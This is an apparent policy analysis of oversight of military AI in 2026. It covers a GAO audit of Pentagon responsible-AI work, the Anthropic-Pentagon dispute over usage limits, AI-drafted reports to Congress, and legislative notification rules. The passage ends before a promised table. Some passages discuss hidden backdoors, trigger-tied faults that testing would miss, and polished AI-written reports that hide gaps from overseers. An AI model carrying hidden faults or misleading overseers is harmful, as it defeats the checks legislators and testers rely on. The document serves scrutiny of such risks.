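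Stanley's office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), leads both the spread of AI through the department and the oversight of Responsible AI. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), the audit that Czyz directed, CDAO officials said the office's Responsible AI Division was meant to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to streamline regulatory barriers.

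The two jobs often go together. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI. A commander has no use for a system that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, and troops who understand a system's limits will use it more readily. The two jobs conflict when testing would delay a system the department wants now. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said moving too slowly posed greater risks to national security than "imperfect alignment".

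That month he also issued an AI strategy calling for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing. Under the strategy, Responsible AI includes using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses. A secretary of defense is entitled to change the department's priorities, and civilian control remained intact. But the staff who promote the older tenets now work for leaders who have publicly treated caution as the greater danger.

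### What GAO found

A Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill called for the audit, which took about two years. GAO's findings on the central offices are its most solid because they rest on CDAO's records and its officials' admissions.

Since 2021 the Responsible AI Working Council has been the main forum where the department's components discuss problems with applying the tenets. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components said that collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit, gives two examples: the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it built its own governance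 system. The council has resumed its meetings but has no charter that fixes its duties or how often it must meet, so it could stop meeting again without breaking any rule.

From 2023, the Responsible AI Division had permission to employ 10 people, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three posts. By April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan were still incomplete. This count gives a minor document the same weight as a major testing tool, so it does not show how much of the important work remained. The vacancies are harder to explain innocently, because the office's responsibilities were growing.

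Stanley did not mention the vacancies or the council in his written statement to the House in May, although both concerned his own office. GAO made them public five months later.

### Ten answers out of more than 300

GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI project each. The components included the military services, two intelligence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included software that recognises targets and "agentic" AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself. The table combines answers from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) with one reported by Military Times.

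| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Would anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Did the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said that none did |
| Had the component set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 yes |
| Had it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | 7 yes |
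| Would sharing resources and best practices help it apply the tenets? | 6 yes |

GAO's sample of ten projects was not designed to represent the department, so it cannot be used to estimate how common a problem is across all the department's AI projects. The department had reported 378 of these by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher, so the sample covered less than 3 per cent of them. Even a random sample of ten would have given only a rough estimate. If three of the ten officials had not known about monitoring, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the department-wide share would have run from about 7 to 65 per cent.

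The survey can still show a gap in at least some projects. If an official close enough to a project to answer questions about it does not know whether anyone will monitor it, the department probably has not decided or has not told the people who need to know. Czyz noted that some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. The answers on risk are harder to interpret, because the six offices that had identified risks may have been more careful than the four that had not, or may have had more dangerous projects.

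The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, almost entirely within the council's long break. It ended before Hegseth's new strategy, so it cannot show whether the push for speed has made oversight worse. The respondents were involved in the projects and had some reason to present them favourably, so the problems they admitted deserve more weight than their assurances.

Two of the survey comments quoted in Bot Mutiny describe obstacles that more staff would not remove. A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. An Air Force respondent said that companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. In that case the military itself faced a supplier's expertise monopoly, and a legislator who asked the Air Force how such a model worked might get an honest answer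 of little use.

### A quick agreement

The Pentagon agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's need for staff. By 22 October, only eight days after publication, it had carried out neither. Its agreement on staffing is more doubtful because CDAO officials had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised.

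The department has also not followed earlier GAO advice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. By May 2026, the department still had not carried out the resulting recommendations, or earlier ones on who was responsible for what. GAO therefore asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act. Audits help detect problems, but GAO can't punish anyone, and a department can agree with its advice for years without following it and face few consequences.

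Some legislators had noticed the problem before the audit appeared. Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said at a 2025 hearing that the department "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what". On 21 September 2026 the Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons complained in a letter that agencies had put faster adoption ahead of effective governance.

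### Moving the chief AI office

The reorganisation that delayed hiring began on 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and chief technology officer. The office had reported directly to the deputy secretary since a memo created it in December 2021. Its predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, started in 2018 under the chief information officer. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, gave CDAO a higher rank than its predecessor so that it would have more power.

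The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the center's first director, argued that moving an office out from under the secretary or deputy signals to the force that the office is not a priority. Feinberg justified the move by saying that one official should connect research with use in the field and that the change would simplify management. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command, said that it could now work faster, partly because it no longer had to maintain its own business office.

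The rapid spread of AI since then suggests that Shanahan was wrong about priorities, at least on adoption. But both sides were arguing mainly about speed. Oversight depends more on whether officials who find a problem can take it to someone with no stake in the programme. CDAO's staff used to report to a deputy secretary who had to balance AI against the department's other work, but they now report to the official responsible for getting new technology into use. A warning that would delay a system has to go through him first, though he may well listen.

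Congress can change this. When officials complained that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had less influence under the same under secretary, Congress required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. It could do the same for CDAO, or place only the Responsible AI Division outside the chain of command that promotes AI.

### Testers and civilian-harm staff

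Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so the office is one of the few sources of technical evidence independent of a programme's own managers. A proposed cut of about two-thirds would greatly reduce its capacity to provide that evidence. Supporters of a smaller office can reasonably argue that the services already test their own weapons and that another review takes time. But AI needs more repeated testing than most equipment, because updating a model can change its behaviour and a system that performs well in one region may fail in another.

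Faster testing can still be rigorous. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, GAO auditors compared the Pentagon's rules with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly by involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting user comments throughout. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices, but its policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one. Its plans for modernising testing depend on highly skilled staff, which is hard to reconcile with such a large cut.

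After a strike, another group of staff is supposed to find out whether civilians died and why. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm, and federal law requires it to operate a centre that analyses such cases and trains the forces. According to Military Times, the department's inspector general reviewed this work in May 2026 and found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

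The loss of the data platform particularly hinders efforts to assess Maven. Investigators might still establish the facts of one notorious strike, such as the one in Minab, but they would need consistent records of thousands of strikes to learn whether AI-assisted strikes kill civilians more or less often than others. The department may eventually be unable to answer that question even if it wants to.

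### What Congress can count

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that the Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies, does not have to publish a list of its uses of AI. The lack of a public list rules out most "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress relies on outsiders to report problems. For that report, GAO's auditors chose Pentagon projects from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. Six months later GAO reported a total of 378, but the lists may define an activity differently, so the two figures can't be used to measure growth.

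The department's total spending on AI is also unclear. In 2022 GAO found that the department's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the money involved, and that its AI inventory left out classified activities. The autonomous warfare request does not clarify the total, because it mixed software with drones, training and maintenance. In his May statement, Stanley cited figures for private investment in AI and an estimate of China's spending on energy and computing, but gave no total for his own department's AI spending.

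Faster contracting may make the money harder to follow. Stanley reported that his office could now award some agreements in as little as 45 days instead of years. These agreements, called "other transactions", fall outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules, which helps attract companies that do not normally work for the government. GAO found in April that the Pentagon did not require officials to record lessons from their AI purchases, and the department agreed to change this.

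The Pentagon plans to make Maven a "program of record", an established programme that normally has its own place in the annual budget. This should make its costs easier for Congress to see, nine years after it began. Stanley criticised such programmes as too slow for AI, and his office has started seven "pacesetting projects" designed for speed. He offered to brief the subcommittee on each.

### Reports to Congress that AI helps to write

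One of these seven projects is GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models. Stanley said in May that it had more than 1.2 million users and that over 30,000 people had received training, which would be about one for every 40 users. Michael said in June that 1.5 million personnel were using commercial AI tools, up from 80,000 in December 2025.

Some Pentagon staff use AI to write reports that Congress requires by law. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Michael as saying that he could load the relevant papers into the system and have it draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take staff 200 hours. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for one such report and called it the best they had written in five years. He did not name the report. His office had to produce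 it, and the committee that received it might have judged it differently.

The Pentagon has good reason to want help with its reports to Congress. Rogelberg, citing GAO data, says Congress required about 500 reports from it in 2000 and 1,400 in 2020. If each took 200 hours, the 2020 reports would take 280,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 135 people. At five hours each, they would take 7,000 hours, or the work of three or four people. Even 135 people is a tiny share of a department of about 3.5 million, but the work falls on specialist offices that may have only a few people who know the subject.

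AI could therefore improve compliance. An office that would have sent its report a year late, or sent two vague pages, might deliver a full account on time. A model can check that a draft answers every question in the law, which tired staff may fail to do. If experts used even a quarter of the time saved to check facts, Congress might receive better reports than before.

Having an AI model write a required report is risky because preparing the report is partly how officials find things out. Someone who spends weeks on one has to call colleagues, notice that two offices disagree and ask an engineer what a system really does. A model working from existing papers can summarise only what somebody has already written down. If given the NSA's early reports to the surveillance court, it would probably have repeated their false description of the alert list.

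Five hours may be enough to check a routine list of contracts, but not to check a judgement about whether a weapon is safe. Committee staff have often been able to tell from a clumsy or evasive passage that an office did not know the answer, and polished writing can mislead them by removing that clue. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring a named official to vouch for each report and list the sources behind its main claims. It could also ask for fewer reports, since 1,400 a year is about 27 a week and easier drafting does not reduce the work of reading them.

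### The British officers' report

Britain's Ministry of Defence has senior officers for responsible AI. Its *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) summarises the ministry's work on governance, risk management, training and accountability for different uses of AI. Members of Parliament and outside experts can read it without a security clearance and compare it with later editions.

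The ministry's account of its own procedures does not establish that soldiers follow them or that the systems work. GAO's auditors came from outside the Pentagon and could question officials, but their review took two years, and they began it because the Senate had asked. Self-reporting and outside audits would work well together. If the Pentagon's Responsible AI staff published a report every year, auditors and legislators would have specific claims to check. With such reports, they would have learned about the empty posts and missed meetings much sooner.

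## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

An Air Force official had complained to GAO about how little AI suppliers disclosed. In autumn 2025 one supplier, Anthropic, also tried to limit what the military could do with its Claude AI models. It would not let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. By November 2026 the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its work, two courts had reached opposite results under different laws, and Congress had not passed a law to settle either question.

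### A contract with two exceptions

The most detailed public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's chief AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other American AI companies received contracts with the same ceiling, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

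Claude Gov's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supplier before March 2026.

The argument began when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

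Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said his company believed AI had made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". A better model would weaken his objection to autonomous weapons while making surveillance easier.

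According to the local radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should set the limits.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence,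 to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to ban those dealings.

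### What rival suppliers accepted

Anthropic's rivals quickly took up the work. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so these companies presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause.

Under that clause, a supplier may still limit a model by building in technical safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, within hours of the break. Amodei told staff in a memo that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the customer that OpenAI gained, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the safeguard works.

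### Two laws, two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. The table is based on Lin's ruling and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
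| What they might do | sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | federal district court in San Francisco | federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | unlawful (27 August) | lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

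Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The only risk analysis was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here," which makes it hard to believe that he expected the company to commit sabotage.

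The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. Section 3252 required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters without that explanation, and Congress, which had written the requirement, did not ask for more.

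The appeals court was more deferential from the start. In April, its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges comparing financial harm to one company with "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He held that a company "manipulates" a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Secretary Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and that it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit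 Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas accepted that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Katsas relied on two episodes, both of which are weaker evidence than they sound. In the first, Claude refused some requests from a government health agency, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an overseas military operation in a conversation with a contractor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The refusals do show that Anthropic's training can stop a model from doing what an official asks, and a commander may reasonably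 worry about that.

The exclusion was still in force in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

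Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely supply chain risks". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks, in which he also said the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those limits are much wider than the two in the court record. Other parts of the government had meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. Lin's ruling cites April news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the company's newer Mythos model.

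### Who understands the model

The Strategic Air Command's planners and the NSA's engineers worked for the government, so a determined president or judge could order them to explain themselves. Anthropic's engineers work for a private company. They know how they trained Claude, but they cannot see what the military asks it or change a copy already running on military systems. The Pentagon knows how it uses Claude and can test it, but it did not build the model and may be unable to explain its behaviour. Members of Congress learn how Claude was trained and how the military uses it only if the company or the department tells them.

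In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, perhaps through a hidden "backdoor". Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change and that altering it requires training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then dropped the claim and argued that a future model might arrive with hidden faults. Michael had said that his office took over such assessments because of its expertise. Lin suspected a pretext rather than ignorance, but in either case the memo would have misinformed a legislator who trusted it.

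The worry about future models is more serious. Testers give a model tasks that resemble its real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models, but this can miss rare faults. If a model goes wrong on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. Someone could also hide a fault by tying it to a request that no tester would think of. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so the same doubt applies to the suppliers that replaced Anthropic.

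### Who should set the limits

Suppose a military intelligence agency buys the phone locations, web histories and purchase records of a million Americans from commercial data brokers, and uses an AI model to pick out people with suspicious connections. Analysts who needed half an hour per person would take 500,000 hours, or about a year for 240 people. A thousand copies of a model that needed one minute per person would finish in about 17 hours. Legislators had less reason to forbid such a search when no agency had enough analysts to do it.

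Existing law may well allow the Pentagon to buy Americans' location data and search it without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Wyden's office in January 2021 that it did not think this ruling applied to data it buys. Its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search purchased location data on Americans. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it. The Pentagon has internal rules on handling information about Americans, but it can rewrite them. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal does not help much, since the department's lawyers might not count searches of purchased data as mass surveillance.

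Few people would learn of the search. The Americans whose data was searched would not know about it, the brokers would know only that they had sold the data, and the model's supplier could not read the requests. The intelligence committees might learn of it if the agency thought it worth reporting or a member asked the right question.

Supporters of Anthropic's refusal can argue that a supplier is a useful check when the law has fallen behind. It understands the model, its staff may hold security clearances, and it can refuse a sale without waiting for Congress. Secret programmes seldom prompt the outside complaints that McCubbins and Schwartz called "fire alarms", but Anthropic did complain, and the public learned that the Pentagon wanted to remove a limit on surveillance. With that limit in the contract, officials who wanted to search the purchased data would have to break the agreement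 or find another supplier, and either way more people would know.

This check is fragile. Anthropic could not detect a breach itself and would depend on someone inside the government to report one. Training a model to refuse the search would remove the need for an informer, but the appeals court treated that kind of training as grounds for exclusion. A rival could also agree to do the work. The next supplier to consider refusing will know that Anthropic estimated the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

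Opponents say the limits give an unelected company a veto over military decisions. Voters can remove a president, and the Senate confirms a secretary of defense, but neither can dismiss Amodei. Opponents also argue that if one company may forbid a lawful search because of its values, another may refuse to help defend an ally its founder dislikes. Michael stated under oath that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Opponents say no commander under missile attack could accept that requirement. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a more moderate argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of vital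 technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

In the data example, the agency might be looking for a foreign spy network, and it would be strange for a software company to stop it. But in practice "lawful" would mean whatever the department's own lawyers thought lawful. Under John Yoo's secret opinions, the NSA's warrantless programme met that standard until other lawyers were allowed to read them. "Veto" is also too strong a word while other suppliers are available. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and Lin stressed that it was free to choose one.

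A third group would leave the limits to Congress. A law would bind every supplier and any model the government built itself, and voters could remove the legislators who wrote it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues from Congress's own words that it designed the supply chain law for different threats, which suggests that the executive is filling a gap legislators left. For purchased data, Congress could require a court's permission before anyone searches for a particular American, forbid profiling people who are not under suspicion, and demand a yearly count of searches, like the one the FBI already provides under Section 702.

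Congress is the best body to set these limits, but it has been slow to act. It did not finish the 2024 bill, and the Senate had only draft rules on weapons. Even with a statute, someone has to check what the software does, as the NSA's alert list showed. Until Congress acts, the decision is in effect left to the executive. A supplier's refusal is most valuable then, as a warning to legislators that a question is unsettled.

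### Keeping models replaceable

Under a more practical proposal, the government would keep its AI models replaceable so that it never depended on one supplier. Military software would send its requests through a common interface instead of one built around a particular model. The department would own the data, the instructions and the tests, approve at least two models for each important task, and practise switching between them. If a supplier refused to allow a use, officials could replace it in days without having to punish it.

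In 2026 the Pentagon was far from this. Its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, and Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition. The military kept using Claude to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. Contractors' trade associations told Lin's court that their members had to re-engineer products containing Anthropic's technology. Switching was easier in some civilian work, where one of Anthropic's partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a rival model.

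AI models are not interchangeable. Instructions that work well with one may fail with another, and each replacement needs new tests, but the Pentagon wants to shrink its testing office. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses.

If the department could replace one model with another, it would depend less on any one company, but Congress would know no more than before. Officials could choose whichever supplier imposed the fewest limits, and a company's refusal would no longer cause delays or attract attention. Frequent changes would also leave committees reading reports about models that the military had already replaced.

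Congress could get more from the arrangement by requiring the department to run the same tests on every approved model and send the results to its committees and GAO. Legislators could then check competing models against one another, much as Weber wanted experts to check one another. If one model marked 2,000 of the million Americans as suspicious and another marked 40,000, a legislator could ask why without any technical training.

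## What legislatures may see of military AI, and the rules Congress has drafted

Even with test results for every AI model the Pentagon had approved, Congress would not know how the military had used a model in a particular operation. Few legislatures have a clear right to that information. In several democracies, the law that gives a committee access to secrets also bars it from examining ongoing operations. American law gives Congress more access, but officials can comply with its notice rules without saying whether software chose the target. In 2026 both chambers of Congress drafted rules that would require the Pentagon to keep better records of what goes wrong with its AI systems.

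### Access to secrets without access to operations

An ongoing-operations exclusion legally bars an oversight committee from examining operations still under way. Malik, Nayak and colleagues looked for such exclusions in the laws governing six oversight bodies in their October 2026 preprint, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. The table follows their reading of the laws and adds Canada, which they discussed but did not score.

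| Body | Legal right to secret material | Power to compel evidence | Access to particular operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: House and Senate intelligence committees | yes | yes | notice of covert action, but not of most military operations |
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | yes | yes | only if the committee and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is no longer under way |
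| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | yes | yes | none, whether the operation is past, current or planned |
| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | yes | limited | none while an operation is under way, and no access to the instructions behind it |
| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | the government must inform it, but can sometimes refuse | no | covers three intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
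| India: Standing Committee on Defence | no | no | no right to operational briefings |
| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | not scored | not scored | a minister can block a harmful review of a current operation, but must give reasons |

The British rule lets the head of the executive block an inquiry into the executive's own operation. The French rule goes further in one respect, because it withholds the instructions a committee would need to find out who had authorised an autonomous weapon. In Canada the minister's block lasts only until the operation ends, while the Australian exclusion is permanent.

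Parliaments passed these laws themselves, so a committee that knows nothing about a current operation has not necessarily lost control to an agency. Malik and colleagues see the exclusions as part of a bargain in which governments shared secrets and legislators promised not to second-guess operations in progress. Another argument for exclusion, separate from the risk of leaks, is that a committee that hears about an operation in advance and says nothing becomes partly responsible for it and may be reluctant to criticise it later. Senator Rockefeller kept a sealed copy of his letter to Cheney because he was in that position.

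The arrangement suits AI less well than it suits a raid or a wiretap, which eventually ends. Software that sorts intelligence or lies dormant in an enemy's network may run for years, with regular updates. If officials count all those years as one operation, an exclusion meant to last a few weeks could cover the programme's whole life.

### Two sets of American committees

In the United States, the legal basis of an operation determines which legislators hear about it. The Congressional Research Service defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the American role. Covert action falls under Title 50 of the US Code, and the executive must generally notify the intelligence committees beforehand. Military operations fall under Title 10. According to the service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, the Pentagon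 generally tells the armed services committees about secret military operations after they have begun, often in a briefing on a larger campaign.

Lawyers have long disputed the line between covert action and "traditional military activity". An administration can therefore influence which committees learn of a cyber attack, and how soon, by choosing whether Cyber Command or an intelligence agency carries it out.

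Section 130f of Title 10 requires the U.S. secretary of defense to notify the defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress) in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military operation". Such operations include attempts to kill or capture specific people, action in self-defence or in defence of foreign partners, and rescues from hostile forces.

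In section 484, the U.S. Congress requires a briefing on cyber operations every three months. The briefing must cover all offensive and significant defensive operations of the previous quarter, broken down by command, along with legal questions and any new authority the President has delegated. The briefers must also supply a classified summary sheet and an unclassified memorandum.

Congress hears about some cyber operations sooner than Malik and colleagues suggest. They emphasise that Congress hears within two days about one strike on a named person but gets only a single combined briefing on three months of cyber attacks, and they overlook two other laws. Under section 395, Congress must receive written notice within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation, such as one with a medium or high risk of collateral effects or political retaliation. Under section 396, it must receive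 notice within 48 hours after the military uses an approved cyber weapon. Section 394, which sends cyber operations to the quarterly briefing, expressly preserves the reporting duty in section 395.

These rules leave considerable gaps. All the deadlines start when an operation ends or a weapon is used, so the committees may have no chance to object beforehand. Section 395 does not cover attacks on a country with which American forces are in publicly acknowledged hostilities, although section 396 has no such exception. An operation usually counts as sensitive only if its risks have been rated medium or high, normally by the people planning it. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change oversight of some cyber operations that prepare the way for a conventional attack. Congress rewrote the section's definition in 2021, so this argument may not fully apply to the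 current law.

The rules also fit AI-assisted bombing poorly. A strike on a named commander requires notice under section 130f, but a strike on a missile site that Maven helped to find may not, unless the Pentagon calls it self-defence. Even when the Pentagon must give notice, the law does not require it to describe the software's role.

Congress has sometimes chosen to be briefed less often. In December 2024 it made a monthly counterterrorism briefing quarterly, while widening it to cover irregular warfare and other sensitive activities.

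### The claim that only one body qualifies

Malik and colleagues scored the six bodies on five points: legal access to secrets, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, power to publish findings, and a remit that includes AI or military cyber operations. Five of the six had both access and closed sessions. The researchers found this encouraging until they asked whether each body could lawfully be notified of a specific operation that was about to start or already under way. On their reading, at most one body, the American pair of intelligence committees, could be, and only for operations under Title 50.

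The authors did the scoring themselves. As a check, they gave the same task to three copies of a language model and added a direct question about current or proposed operations. All three copies gave the same answer in 30 of 36 cases, and all concluded that the American committees qualified fully and the German panel partly. But their answers matched the authors' scores exactly in only 53 per cent of cases, and the copies agreed poorly about which bodies could compel evidence. Copies of one model have the same training and may misread a law in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The authors acknowledge that the exercise does not replace a second human coder.

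The result also depends on which committees the paper scores. Except in India, they are committees that watch intelligence services, although the paper's subject is largely military. Britain and Germany also have parliamentary defence committees, which the paper does not score. In the United States, the defence committees already receive the 48-hour notices. "At most one" therefore applies only to the scored committees and to notice before or during an operation. The finding looks soundest for Britain and Australia, where the paper quotes explicit exclusions. By the paper's own account, nobody has yet tested the German and French provisions on a military cyber operation.

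The paper's three case studies add little support. They are Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges; NotPetya, a destructive Russian attack in 2017; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure. According to the paper, no legislature reviewed any of them beforehand. But nobody would expect independent legislative review in Russia or China. For Stuxnet, the paper relies on a journalist's book, which may not reveal what a few members of Congress heard in secret.

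They also describe Volt Typhoon as driven by AI. The method they mention, "living off the land", means using software already on the victim's network, which does not require AI. Without independent evidence that AI drove Volt Typhoon, it does not support their argument that cyber attacks are becoming more autonomous.

### One deployment under a 72-hour rule

The paper's proposal, which does not depend on its case studies, would require a government to notify a designated committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber weapon that might affect civilian infrastructure. The rule would cover any system that can attack without a person approving each engagement. As in Canada, a minister could postpone the committee's review while the operation ran, but would have to give reasons and allow the review once it ended.

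Suppose that at noon on 10 January, a commander at Cyber Command authorises a program to disable the air-defence computers of a country that the United States is not fighting. The program itself selects which machines to attack, and some of them share a network with a regional power grid. It makes its first attack on 12 January and its last on 20 February. The table shows when legislators would hear about it, assuming that officials consider it sensitive and treat it as a single operation.

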